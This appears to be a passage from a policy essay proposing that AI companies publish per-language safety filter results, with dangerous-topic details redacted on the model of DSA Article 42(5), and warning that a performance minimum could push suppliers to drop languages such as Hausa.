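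The most dangerous topics may justify an exception, and the DSA has a useful model. Under Article 42(5), a very large platform or search engine can remove details from its published risk assessments and audits if publishing them would create significant security weaknesses, but it must send regulators the full versions and explain why it removed the details. AI companies could do the same with their results on weapons and cyberattacks, and publish the rest by language.

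A minimum could also lead companies to drop languages instead of improving their filters for them. If a supplier can't reach 0.95 in Hausa, the cheapest response is to take Hausa off its list of supported languages. That would at least warn customers, but Hausa speakers would keep writing to assistants in their language, and their messages would still go through the same filter.
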